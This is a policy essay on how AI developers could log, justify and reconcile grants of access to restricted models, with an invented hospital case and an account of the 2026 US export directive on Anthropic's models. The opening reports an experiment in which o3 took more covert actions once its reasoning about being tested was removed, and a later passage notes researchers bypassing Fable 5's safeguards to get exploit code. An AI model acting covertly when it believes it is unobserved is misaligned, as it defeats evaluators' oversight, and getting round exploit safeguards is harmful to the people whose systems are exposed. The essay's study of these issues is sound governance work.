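What an evaluator can do with a model can change the result of a test. Apollo, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI on an experiment in which they edited the o3 model's reasoning. Removing passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. An evaluator limited to ordinary queries couldn't have run that experiment. Anyone comparing two evaluators' findings therefore needs to know exactly what each could do.

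It is unclear whether any developer has formally adopted either scheme. In 2024 Kembery and Reed credited only Anthropic with a safety framework that addressed access controls and tiers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published tiers and admission criteria, which are part of a Responsible Access Policy, but both companies sort applicants mainly by type of work, not by the matrix or by AL1 to AL3. Some elements of AL2 were in use before Charnock and colleagues named it, since both companies had given British and US government testers details of their safeguards. But outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. A think tank has made the best-documented use of the levels so far.

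### The applicant and the access

The first field identifies the applicant by legal name and registration number, with the date and method of each check. An investigator can then confirm that the organisation behind an account is the one the developer approved. The field should also list what the developer did not check. Five U.S. senators wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time when the June order barred foreign nationals. If each entry had shown whether the customer had verified its users' nationality, Anthropic could at least have seen which customers, if any, might keep their access. Collecting everyone's nationality would be intrusive, so a developer might ask for it only for models likely to face export restrictions.

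The entry should also name the sponsor, the employee who proposed the applicant or guided the application through the process. In a programme that works by invitation, as Project Glasswing did at first, somebody has to propose each candidate. If one sponsor's candidates nearly always succeed, a reviewer has a reason to compare those candidates' files with the others.

The entry should give the exact model version and state whether the grant extends to later versions. OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber even from organisations eligible for GPT-5.6-Cyber, so an entry that only mentions "the cyber model" would not show whether a customer had permission for the version it was using.

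An entry should record the access level as a list rather than a number, showing each thing the recipient can do and how the developer delivers the model. It should also include what the applicant requested, because an applicant who asks for fine-tuning and gets only queries has received a partial refusal, which an entry marked only "approved" wouldn't show. The entry should flag downloadable weights, since the developer can't take them back. Hurel and colleagues cite LLaMA, which Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023 and which then appeared in full, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Expiry dates and withdrawal conditions have little effect once a recipient has the weights, so most of the scrutiny has to happen before access begins.

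Some access extends beyond the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes evaluators who work inside a company with access to its live internal systems, an approach that the evaluation group METR first piloted in March 2026. AL1 to AL3 don't cover this, so the entry would have to name the internal systems, documents and meetings open to the evaluators.

The developer should separately list each safeguard it has switched off, naming the filter and the workspace where it no longer applies. If a customer's account later produces a working exploit, this field shows whether a safeguard failed or the developer had deliberately removed it. The permitted purpose helps an investigator decide whether the customer was entitled to request the exploit. It should be as specific as "finding flaws in the applicant's own code, on test copies", because a vague purpose like "defensive security"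 could include testing a stranger's server.

A stated purpose is also easy to invent. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes that, for AI systems, a declared purpose can never place a system in a lower tier than its capabilities demand. A similar rule could require applicants to show that their work needs a safeguard removed, not just that their purpose is harmless.

The field for users and places covers who may use the account, how many people they may add, where they work and which person is accountable for them. Lavinda found that nine of the ten academic programmes in the study stated who could apply, but between five and seven didn't say who was accountable for how the access was used or for people added later. The count is a range because two rounds of coding differed on whether duties to manage an account amount to liability. An entry can avoid that ambiguity by naming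 one accountable person.

Limits on volume help to detect copying. Someone who sends a model enough well-chosen questions can train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of such theft as medium even for people who can only send queries. If the entry records how much use the stated work is likely to need, staff can tell a large but expected scan from traffic that needs explaining.

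### The grounds for the decision

In the evidence field, the reviewer lists the documents received and their dates, and notes whether anyone confirmed them independently. A firm's statement that it repairs flaws quickly is weaker evidence than its repair records, and the entry should show which the reviewer had. The documents themselves can stay in a restricted file.

The criterion field gives the exact rule and the version in force on the day of the decision. Rules can change within months, as OpenAI's did for Daybreak. Without the version, a later reader couldn't tell whether two applicants got different answers because staff treated them differently or because the rule had changed.

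Criteria should also cover the risks of denying access. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues that developers often base access decisions on how attackers could misuse a capability, without systematically assessing whether defenders could use it safely. It proposes three approaches to cyber models: Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. Defenders normally have to be more mature to get access to more capable models, though technical controls can let a developer admit less mature ones. "Maturity" is a useful criterion only if the developer defines it by something a reviewer can check, such as how long an organisation takes to repair a serious flaw.

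A short fixed list of outcomes makes decisions comparable. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, policy consultant De Mooy (2026) suggests one for the federal review of developers' models: proceed, proceed with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length, or restriction under a named legal authority. Each decision would include a written rationale. Developers could use a similar list for their decisions about applicants: approved, approved with limits, refused, deferred for more evidence, changed, or withdrawn.

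The reasons should connect the evidence to the criterion, as in "Repairs take 44 days and the limit is 30," so that the applicant can dispute the finding or fix the problem. Writing "Doesn't meet our standards" only repeats the outcome.

The approver field records who made the decision and anyone who gave a second opinion, along with their interests in the outcome. Those interests may be personal, such as shares in the applicant or a former job there, or they may come with the approver's position, as when a sales manager's bonus depends on the contract. Kembery and Reed point out that a style of access may attract paying customers and benefit the company even though it makes malicious users more capable. If the log lists the sponsor and the approver separately, a reviewer can easily spot cases where one person was both.

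Outside requests need a separate field because they can change a decision without appearing in the applicant's file. Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about the release of GPT-5.6 two days before the company limited it, according to *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). The public doesn't know what the two agreed, though the Associated Press reported that only customers approved by the administration could use the preview. A useful entry would give the date of any such contact, the people involved, what they asked for, any legal authority they cited, and what the company did differently as a result.

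Requests can also come from investors, cloud companies or large customers, and the field should cover them all. Staff should write "none" if there were no requests, because an empty field could also mean that somebody forgot to fill it in. If secrecy rules prevent a full description, the entry can at least refer to a restricted file.

The company's entry will give only its own side of the conversation. In the same letter, the five senators asked the administration how it documents the model changes it demands from developers, "formally or informally". If the administration also kept a note of the conversation, an investigator could compare the two accounts.

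### When access starts and ends

The start date is when the recipient may begin using the model, which may be later than the date of approval. If suspicious activity took place before the start date, an investigator knows that the grant can't explain it.

If access has an expiry date, whoever wants it to continue has to act. Hurel and colleagues list access that outlasts its authorised period among their seven main security risks, and recommend login credentials that expire automatically, contracts with end dates, and a search for dormant evaluation accounts. These controls need an actual date. "Until the project ends" is not specific enough, because a computer can't act on it and people may disagree about when the project ended.

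On the review date, which comes earlier, staff check whether the facts behind the decision still hold. The applicant may have a new owner, its accountable person may have left, or a newer public model may have made the restriction pointless. Lavinda found that seven of the ten academic programmes reported no measure of use or results, so their public information did not show whether the access had achieved anything. At the review, staff could ask for one or two simple measures, such as the number of flaws repaired.

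Conditions for withdrawal are the events that would lead the developer to reduce or end access early. Writing them down at the start lets the recipient know what to avoid and makes it harder for the developer to punish criticism and invent a reason afterwards. The list can't anticipate everything, so the developer will sometimes withdraw access for a reason that isn't listed. The developer should then say so in the entry for that withdrawal and explain why the case couldn't wait for a change in the terms.

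### Refusals, exceptions and withdrawals

Suppose a developer approves 40 large companies and 10 small ones. If 50 large companies and 200 small ones applied, the developer approved 80% of the large and 5% of the small. If 400 large companies and 12 small ones applied, it approved 10% of the large and 83% of the small. The list of approvals is the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which group had the better chance.

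A lower acceptance rate for small companies doesn't prove unfairness, since their applications may have been weaker. To test that explanation, the log should record the evidence, criterion and reasons for both accepted and refused applications. It should also include abandoned applications, because a developer can exclude small firms while keeping its refusal rate low if it keeps asking them for more documents until they give up.

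In invitation-only programmes, the organisations a developer passes over never applied, so there is no application to record. The log should instead include every candidate that staff seriously considered, with the reasons for each decision. Kembery and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria for granting, withholding and withdrawing access, and these entries would show whether a company had followed its criteria. They still wouldn't reveal the organisations that nobody thought of, which is an argument for open applications.

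Some refusals, such as those after a failed automated identity check, involve no human reviewer. Writing a full entry for each would be impractical, but software can record which check failed, which version of the rule it applied and when. Accounts withdrawn together can share a single explanation. When OpenAI removed a group of Daybreak Blue accounts after a fault in its verification, one entry describing the fault and listing the accounts would have been enough.

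An exception is a decision to grant access to someone who doesn't meet a criterion, or to refuse someone who does. The entry should name the rule the developer set aside, the reason, the approver and an end date. Each individual with Daybreak Red access would need such an entry. A few well-justified exceptions are no cause for concern, but if most successful applicants in a category are exceptions, the published rule no longer describes how the company decides. De Mooy wants the government to keep a public log of waivers and extensions in its own review of models, partly for use when the reviewing authority fails to report. A developer could keep the same kind of list, whether or not it published it.

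The log should record each withdrawal of access, because an outsider can see that an account has stopped working but not whether access expired, the customer gave it up, or the developer revoked it to punish a breach. The entry should give the reason and, for a breach, the condition the recipient broke. Over time, a reviewer can then see whether the developer treats important customers the same way as others for the same breach.

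### Two suppliers of hospital software

In this invented case, two companies ask a developer for a restricted model that is good at finding security flaws. Wardlight maintains software that 140 hospitals use to order medicines, and Pellam Clinical maintains software that delivers laboratory results in 150 hospitals. Both want the model without the filter that stops it writing exploits, so that they can check which flaws an attacker could really use.

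| Field | Wardlight, 2 March | Pellam, 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant and identity | Company registration and signatory checked on 18 February; users' nationality not checked | Same checks on 24 February |
| Sponsor | Developer's head of health partnerships | None; applied through the website |
| Model version | Version 4.1 only | Asked for version 4.1 |
| Access level | Queries through the API; asked for fine-tuning but didn't get it | Asked for queries through the API |
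| Safeguards switched off | Exploit filter, in one workspace | Asked for the same |
| Permitted purpose | Finding and repairing flaws in its own code, on test copies | Asked for the same |
| Users and places | Six named engineers in Dublin; the head of security is accountable | Proposed five named engineers in Leeds |
| Volume | 500 million tokens a month | Asked for 400 million |
| Evidence | Proof of control over the code; two hospital references; a recent outside security test; its own statement that repairs take less than 30 days | The same first three items; repair records, supplied at the reviewer's request, with a median of 44 days |
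| Criterion | Rule H2: software is essential to patient care, and the median time to repair serious flaws is 30 days or less | Rule H2 |
| Decision and reasons | Approved with limits: meets H2, but finding flaws doesn't require fine-tuning | Refused: software is essential, but repairs take too long; may reapply |
| Approver and conflicts | Access manager; no conflict declared | Same manager; no conflict declared |
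| Outside requests | Health ministry official phoned on 25 February to ask for a quick answer; manager noted no effect on the outcome | None |
| Start | 4 March | Not applicable |
| Expiry | 31 August | Not applicable |
| Review date | 1 June | On receipt of new evidence |
| Conditions for withdrawal | Testing live hospital systems; sharing logins; refusing to supply records | Not applicable |

In April Pellam learns that Wardlight has the model and complains. The evidence fields show that the manager accepted Wardlight's word about its repair times but asked Pellam for records. Without those fields the refusal would look sound, since the same manager applied the same rule to both and Pellam failed it.

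Wardlight also had a sponsor and a friendly phone call from a ministry, while Pellam had neither. The manager may have become more careful in the intervening week, so this difference doesn't prove favouritism, but it does justify asking Wardlight for the same records. Those records show a median repair time of 41 days, so Wardlight never met the rule either.

On 20 April the developer narrows Wardlight's grant. Leaving it unchanged would be unfair to Pellam, but ending it would interrupt useful work, because Wardlight has used the model to find 23 flaws and still has nine to repair. The developer restores the exploit filter, cuts the number of users from six to three, and brings the expiry date forward to 30 June. Wardlight can still use the model to search for flaws, but not to produce working attacks, which might stay on its computers for six weeks while it prepares a repair.

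A new entry records the change and refers back to the 2 March entry, which stays unchanged, so later readers can see what the manager believed at the time. The new entry also marks the remaining access as an exception to rule H2, gives the unfinished repairs as the reason, and notes that none of the original conditions for withdrawal had occurred; the fault lay in the developer's checking.

The developer then offers Pellam the same reduced access and records this as a fourth entry. *Asymmetry by Design* supports using tighter controls to admit defenders who aren't ready for the full model. The developer may also need to rewrite H2, since two ordinary hospital suppliers failed it by 11 and 14 days and it may be too strict for the sector.

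If the log had been only a list of approvals, Pellam's complaint would have failed. The list would have contained Wardlight's name and perhaps its tier, and the developer could truthfully have replied that Pellam didn't meet the rule.

### Urgent decisions and legal risk

Filling in 17 fields takes time, which is a problem when a decision is urgent. A hospital group under attack may need access to a model the same evening, and a developer that discovers a stolen login has to close the account immediately. Staff who have to write a full justification first may act too late, or act and never record the decision.

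Staff could fill in a short form when they make the decision, recording the recipient, the model version, the access level, any safeguards switched off, the approver, the start time and a one-sentence reason. An urgent grant would also have an expiry date a few days away. Staff would then have a fixed period, perhaps five working days, to complete the rest of the log entry.

A grant that is still unfinished at its deadline can lapse. An unfinished withdrawal should go to a more senior person who must confirm or reverse it, because letting it lapse would return the account to a possible intruder. Developers would also need to watch how often staff use the short form, since calling everything urgent is an easy way to avoid giving reasons.

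The June suspension shows why the deadline matters. According to the senators' letter, Anthropic disabled both models within hours, and the two sides then negotiated privately for 18 days. An emergency can excuse a record with little detail on the first day, but much less so by the third week. The senators asked the administration for its standards for emergency action, timelines for decisions, and a way to have those decisions reconsidered.

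Legal exposure is the harder part of the objection. A rejected applicant who sues may obtain the log, and a careless sentence in it could support a claim of discrimination or defamation, so company lawyers may prefer to record refusals without reasons. But leaving the field empty doesn't remove the risk, because emails, chat messages and employees' memories would remain as evidence. A reason the company writes down only after a complaint is also less believable than one it recorded on the day of the decision. If the company treated applicants fairly, a dated entry is some of the best evidence it could offer.

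Some reasons are risky to write down. A developer might refuse a firm because of a confidential warning that it works for a hostile intelligence service. The entry could ruin an innocent company if the warning is wrong, or expose the source if it is right. De Mooy accepts narrow redactions for national security in the government's explanations to developers. A developer could likewise name the criterion in the main entry and keep the warning in a file that only a few people can open. Lawyers' advice can also be kept in a separate file. Any retention periods set by law would apply to all these records.

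For ordinary refusals, careful wording removes much of the risk. Pellam can check a statement like "Median repair time of 44 days against a limit of 30." If the entry instead reads "Management doesn't take security seriously," the developer might have to defend that opinion in court, and Pellam wouldn't know what to fix.

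## Keeping the records in step with actual access

A decision log records the access the developer intended to give. The accounts that can reach the model soon differ from the log as customers hire and lose staff, cloud companies update their own lists, and end dates pass. Reconciliation means comparing the access register with live accounts to find access that nobody approved or that should have ended. It can also find approved organisations that still can't use the model.

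### From approval to closure

After an approval, somebody has to create an account or change the permissions on an existing one. The recipient may then need permission from its own institution. Lavinda calls the distance between an award and authorised use inside the institution the "authorization gap". The study covers ten academic programmes, drawn from 15 candidates. Lavinda saved the candidates' public terms on 19 September 2026 and classified them in two separate passes, both with help from an AI model. Lavinda had expected many hidden institutional requirements, but each pass found only three. In eight or nine of the ten programmes, though, the terms didn't clearly establish that a researcher could start the intended work after an award without further action by the institution. The two passes agreed on this point for only five programmes, so the finding is better evidence of unclear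 terms than of actual barriers.

A researcher's access period may already be running while they wait for a university to reply. Lavinda found that Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program grants access for 365 days, or about 182 for high-risk work. By the end of the study, Lavinda had waited 18 days for a university's reply, which would use up about a tenth of the shorter term, and the university still hadn't replied when the paper came out. Lavinda proposes that programmes report how many awards lead to any use, how long it takes for use to begin, and whether the work is still active after a fixed period such as 90 days. A developer could support this by adding the date of first use to its access register.

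Once the account works, people share it. A login called "security-team" identifies the organisation using the model but not the person. If one of four colleagues leaves and the others don't change the password, the former employee can still get in, and nothing in the register looks wrong. The customer may also treat contractors as part of the team when the developer's terms cover only employees. A contractor with two clients might use one client's account to do the other's work. A register should therefore include each contractor's employer and the date their engagement ends.

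Customers can also build the model into an internal tool. The developer then sees a single machine account, and only the customer knows who is using it. If the tool is open to the whole company, a grant for six engineers can give thousands of people access.

A cloud reseller may keep its own allow-list of the customer accounts that can use a restricted model. The developer approves an organisation by name, but the allow-list may contain only account numbers, so somebody has to match the two. After the developer withdraws approval, a customer with several cloud accounts can keep using the model until the reseller has removed all of them from the list.

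The developer's own staff may not appear in the register, because engineers, testers and support workers get access through their jobs, without an application or a logged decision. Someone who moves from security testing to sales may keep the old permissions for years. The simplest remedy is to treat staff access as a grant with an end date and link it to personnel records, so that a change of job triggers a review.

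Renewing a grant at its end date needs a new decision, even a brief one. Otherwise an account manager can extend the account while the register still shows the grant as expired. Closing an account means blocking the password and also cutting off API keys, linked cloud accounts and automated agents, which may all keep working after the last person has logged out.

A dormant account is harder to judge because the customer may have abandoned it, never managed to activate it, or kept it for an emergency. Inactivity is a reason to ask the customer before closing the account, but an account past its end date should close regardless.

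### The directive of 12 June

The Commerce Department's June order was a letter from Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday the 12th. Its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), was that Anthropic obtain an individual licence before exporting or transferring "the Mythos or Fable models" to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter included "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, even those in California.

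The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic later found that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

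The June letter relied on a new legal basis by treating use of a model through an API as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review called the question unsettled, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the department's export-control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to.

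*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company shut out everyone because it couldn't check nationality in real time and the order took effect immediately. That explanation is much stronger for Fable 5 than for Mythos 5. By Anthropic's account, Fable 5 had gone out to hundreds of millions of people, too many for any company to check their nationalities in an evening. Mythos 5 had gone only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic could have phoned each partner to ask which of its users were American, though it would have had to trust the answers and block everyone else in the meantime. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) notes that the complete shutdown may also have served a political purpose. The suspension is good evidence that Anthropic's records didn't include users' nationality, but weaker evidence that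 the company couldn't have kept Mythos 5 running for some partners.

A nationality field wouldn't have been enough either. If five people share a login and one of them is Canadian, the developer can't tell that from a record of the account holder's American passport. The developer needs to know who is using the model, which requires individual logins and a check on each person.

### Who kept Mythos Preview

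OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order* summarises a Bloomberg report that some of the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing, including banks and technology firms, were still using the older model, Claude Mythos Preview. The industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco confirmed that they were. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Heise's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, so the public doesn't know how many organisations kept access.

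Anthropic had read the order as covering only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The demand quoted from the letter refers more loosely to "the Mythos or Fable models", though the letter may have defined the term elsewhere. Staff carrying out such an order need a register that distinguishes versions. If it lists a bank only as having "Mythos", they can't tell whether to cut the bank off.

Press accounts of access for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also differ. On 1 June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic would let the agency join Glasswing. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* reported that ENISA learned after the order that it would no longer get access, while Heise wrote that ENISA had lost access. The Next Web's version fits the earlier report better, since ENISA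 had been invited but probably had no working account. A register with separate statuses for invited, approved and active organisations would show whether ENISA ever had access.

Customers also set their own access rules. Heise reported that JPMorgan Chase had cut off its staff in Hong Kong as international companies adopted strict geographical rules for Anthropic's models. A company can enforce a rule about location more easily than one about nationality, but a location rule blocks an American in Hong Kong and admits a Chinese citizen in New York. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to evaluate whether they needed internal controls on their AI users' nationality.

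### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. Axios reported that the letter removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an attached Annex A and for their foreign employees. It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained subject to controls, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

Annex A was in effect an access register approved by the government. It let Anthropic check whether a customer was on a list instead of checking each user's nationality, which it couldn't do. The approval didn't automatically give customers access. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying the next day that it was still "working to provision the approved set of providers". The passages of the letter that reporters published mention foreign employees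 but not foreign contractors, so a customer with contractors on its security team would have had to ask whether they were covered.

A third letter, dated 30 June, lifted the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July. For customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, Anthropic promised only to restore it "as quickly as possible". It was still coordinating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for the remaining Glasswing partners, although the legal restriction had gone.

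For a few days in late June and early July, a customer's access depended on the model, whether the customer was listed on Annex A, and which company hosted its account. To show which customers could use which models on a given day, a register needs the date of each change on each channel, because the date of the government's letter shows only the earliest that access could have changed.

### RUSI's ratings of leftover access and stolen logins

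Hurel and colleagues have made the most detailed assessment of what can go wrong when access continues after approval ends or an unauthorized person gets hold of a login. RUSI consulted 39 experts for the paper through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and in individual conversations. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. The paper covers access by outside evaluators of closed models, not ordinary customers.

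The paper rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. High means the access is a primary route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access makes the attack significantly easier, and low means its contribution is indirect or limited. The table gives the ratings for the two risks most relevant to reconciliation.

| What the evaluator can reach | Stolen or leaked credentials | Access that outlasts its approval |
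|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Medium |
| Settings and standing instructions | Medium | Medium |
| The model's internals, to read | Medium | Not applicable |
| The model's internals, to change | Medium | High |
| Training data | Medium | Not applicable |
| Test data and results | Medium | Not applicable |
| Tools and connections to other systems | Not applicable | High |
| Computing infrastructure | High | High |

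Infrastructure gets the highest rating for both risks. It is a valuable target, and access to it is considered the hardest to detect and revoke. For queries, the worry is that someone can extract far more information over months of unnoticed access than in a week.

These are expert judgements, which the paper calls indicative, and some cells are hard to defend. An evaluator who can still read a model's weights after the contract has ended has plenty of time to copy them, yet the matrix marks leftover access as not applicable there. It also marks stolen credentials as not applicable to tools and connections, although the paper includes login tokens in that row. The paper says that both risks amplify threats across every type of access, which is hard to reconcile with four empty cells. A developer could reasonably treat those cells as unrated instead of safe.

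Under the recommended controls, the developer would be responsible for automatic login expiry, multifactor authentication, physical security keys, and giving each person the least access that the work requires. Developer and evaluator would both regularly check who has access, work through a checklist when someone leaves, and watch for unusual activity. Evaluators would also have to pass a security assessment before they get access, and report any breach. Automatic expiry is probably the most useful of these controls because it works even if everyone forgets about the account, but it doesn't stop someone from using a stolen login until the grant ends, which could be months later.

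### What past incidents reveal

There is little evidence from real incidents. Hurel and colleagues draw most of their examples from related problems, and note that companies disclose little about incidents involving frontier models. Their example of access that outlasts its approval is an Anthropic contractor that left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning work open to anyone. The cause was a badly configured folder rather than an account that should have been closed, and nobody reported any malicious use.

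In August 2025, Google's security researchers reported that attackers had stolen login tokens belonging to Drift, a chatbot that companies connect to their Salesforce customer databases. These tokens let one service act inside another without a password. The attackers used them to copy large volumes of customer data, which they then searched for more passwords and keys. No restricted AI model was involved, but the same thing could happen to any approved customer that connects a model to other software. A list of approved people wouldn't include the chatbot, so a register should cover software that holds a login as well as staff.

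The leak of Meta's LLaMA is the clearest case of a restricted model spreading beyond its approved recipients, but reconciliation couldn't have detected it, because people don't need an account with the developer to run a downloaded copy.

### What activity logs keep, and for how long

Most providers delete the most revealing parts of their activity logs within weeks or months.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the published practices of large providers. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. With approval, customers can have their content excluded from the logs or have OpenAI retain nothing. Google's cloud service keeps such logs for 90 days, or 60 for designated models, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. Evidence of misuse of Fable 5 could therefore last twice as long at Google as under Anthropic's 30-day rule. Ansari dates the provider documents to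 22 May 2026, more than two weeks before Fable 5 went on sale, so at least the Google figure for Fable must come from a later version or from terms written in advance. That figure needs checking against the current terms.

The logs also differ in what they contain. All the providers that Ansari examined record how many tokens each request uses and which account sent it. OpenAI gives customers' administrators the history needed for a reconciliation, which covers changes to users, projects and API keys. Google always records administrative changes, but a customer has to turn on the log of who read which data. For models that Google sells on behalf of other developers, customers can record full requests and replies only if they use a regional connection. Google then writes these records to a database that the customer owns, so a developer investigating a customer might have to ask that customer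 for them.

These logs identify accounts more reliably than they identify people. Ansari tested each method of oversight against 12 combinations of an attacker's skill and role, such as a highly capable user or a dishonest company running the model. Account identity and request tracing was adequate in two combinations, partly adequate in two, inadequate in two and not applicable in the other six.

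Keeping usage logs for only a short time protects customers' privacy, but during a long grant the logs may be deleted before the developer discovers unauthorised access. Suppose a developer discovers on day 200 of a 365-day grant that a contractor's login should have been closed on day 60. If it keeps logs for 30 days, it can examine the contractor's use since day 170 but not during the first 110 days of unauthorised access. A developer could keep a much smaller record for the life of the grant, with only the login, the channel, the date and the number of requests. This would show whether the contractor used the login after day 60, though not what they asked.

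### A worked reconciliation

In this invented example, a developer offers a restricted model on its own platform and through one cloud reseller. Its register contains 120 current grants, each tied to one account, with 85 on the developer's platform and 35 at the reseller. On 1 September, staff export the register, the reseller's allow-list and the list of live accounts on the developer's platform. They run the exports at the same hour so that a change made between them doesn't look like an error. They compare account numbers because a company's name can be spelled several ways.

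| Result | Developer's platform | Cloud reseller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the register and live | 82 | 31 | 113 |
| In the register but not live | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Live but not in the register | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| All accounts in the register | 85 | 35 | 120 |
| All live accounts | 88 | 41 | 129 |

There are 23 mismatches, made up of 16 accounts that shouldn't be there and seven approved customers who can't get in. Comparing only the totals would show nine accounts too many, because the seven missing accounts partly cancel out the 16 extra ones.

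Staff look up the 16 accounts in the decision log. Eight had grants that have expired. Five of those eight are at the reseller, which never received the end dates. Three accounts belong to subsidiaries of approved customers, whose cloud administrators asked the reseller to add them. Two are test accounts that the developer's engineers created. One has a valid approval that somebody forgot to copy into the register. Staff find no decision for the last two, both at the reseller.

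The developer corrects the register for the valid approval and closes the engineers' test accounts until someone justifies them. It suspends the subsidiaries' accounts and invites them to apply. Two of the eight customers whose approvals had expired asked for a renewal in August and are still waiting for an answer. The developer gives those two a seven-day extension, which it logs as a decision, and suspends the other six.

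The developer suspends the two unexplained accounts immediately. One is an old demonstration account that belongs to the reseller's sales team and has sent no requests in the past 30 days. The other has sent 9,000. Its account number differs by one digit from that of an approved hospital group, which is among the four cloud customers unable to get in. A reseller employee mistyped the number in June, which gave a stranger the hospital group's access and locked the group out. The activity log covers only August, so the developer can read what the stranger asked that month but not in June or July.

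The other three cloud customers in that group are waiting for the reseller's next update. The three customers on the developer's own platform have an administrator who never finished the set-up, and a phone call to each is enough to fix that.

The 113 matching accounts may still have the wrong people in them, so staff also check a sample. At one electricity company, the register lists six approved engineers, but the account has eight logins. Five belong to approved engineers, two belong to contractors nobody mentioned, and one is a shared login called "soc-night". The sixth engineer left in July, and the night shift has used the shared login since. The company's use of the model is probably legitimate, but the developer can't attribute any of the night shift's requests to a person.

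The developer asks the company to replace the shared login with individual ones and to submit the contractors' names for approval. A computer can compare account numbers in seconds, so the developer can do this every day. Checking who uses the accounts requires the customer's help, so a developer with 120 customers might do it every three months, and more often for customers with the fewest safeguards.

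## Detecting altered or missing entries

Comparing the register with live accounts is only useful if the decision log behind the register is genuine. In the invented hospital case, after Pellam complained, the manager could have reopened Wardlight's March entry and typed "repair records supplied". A company that runs its own database can usually change both the entry and its edit history, so an outsider has little reason to trust either.

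Anyone who kept an earlier summary of an append-only log can prove it if an old entry is changed, though the log doesn't prevent the change. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), a proposal for auditable receipts from AI systems, builds on well-established methods for detecting such changes.

### Hashes and hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns a text or file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the hashes of "hello" and "Hello" begin 2cf24dba and 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, or to work back from a hash to its input except by guessing. Someone who has only the 64 characters can therefore check whether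 a document is the original.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes entry 2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. Updating the stored hash changes entry 3's own hash, which breaks the link to entry 4, and so on to the end of the log. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) suggests this structure for a ledger of how public participation influences AI systems.

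After altering an entry, a company can recalculate the whole chain of hashes in moments, and the result looks valid. Only someone outside the company who has kept one of the later hashes would notice the change. The proposal therefore allows for periodically storing a hash with an outside service, but doesn't require a public blockchain.

A chain also can't show that its most recent entries are missing. *PerceptFence* (2026) describes a design for AI assistants that watch a user's screen, which stores their decisions in a SHA-256 chain. The paper reports that the design's check accepts an empty list or a log that stops early. A developer who kept access records this way could delete the last ten decisions and still pass the check. Chains are also slow to check, because proving that an old entry belongs to a chain requires computing a hash for every later entry.

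### A tree of eight entries

A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, makes the proof much shorter. Suppose the developer in the hospital case has eight decisions in its log by the end of April. Wardlight's approval is entry 2, Pellam's refusal is entry 3, and the April decisions about the two firms are entries 7 and 8. The other four are about other applicants.

```
                     root
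              /                \
         H1234                  H5678
        /     \                /     \
     H12       H34          H56       H78
    /   \     /   \        /   \     /   \
   H1   H2   H3   H4      H5   H6   H7   H8
```

The developer hashes each entry to get H1 to H8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so H12 is the hash of H1 followed by H2. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root. The root is only 64 characters long, but it depends on every character of every entry.

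Pellam wants to check that the log contains its refusal, with the reasons the developer gave. It has the text of entry 3 and the published root. The developer sends three hashes, H4, H12 and H5678, which form an inclusion proof. Pellam hashes its entry to get H3 and combines that with H4 to get H34. It combines H12 with H34 to get H1234, then H1234 with H5678 to get a root. If this matches the published root, entry 3 is in the log.

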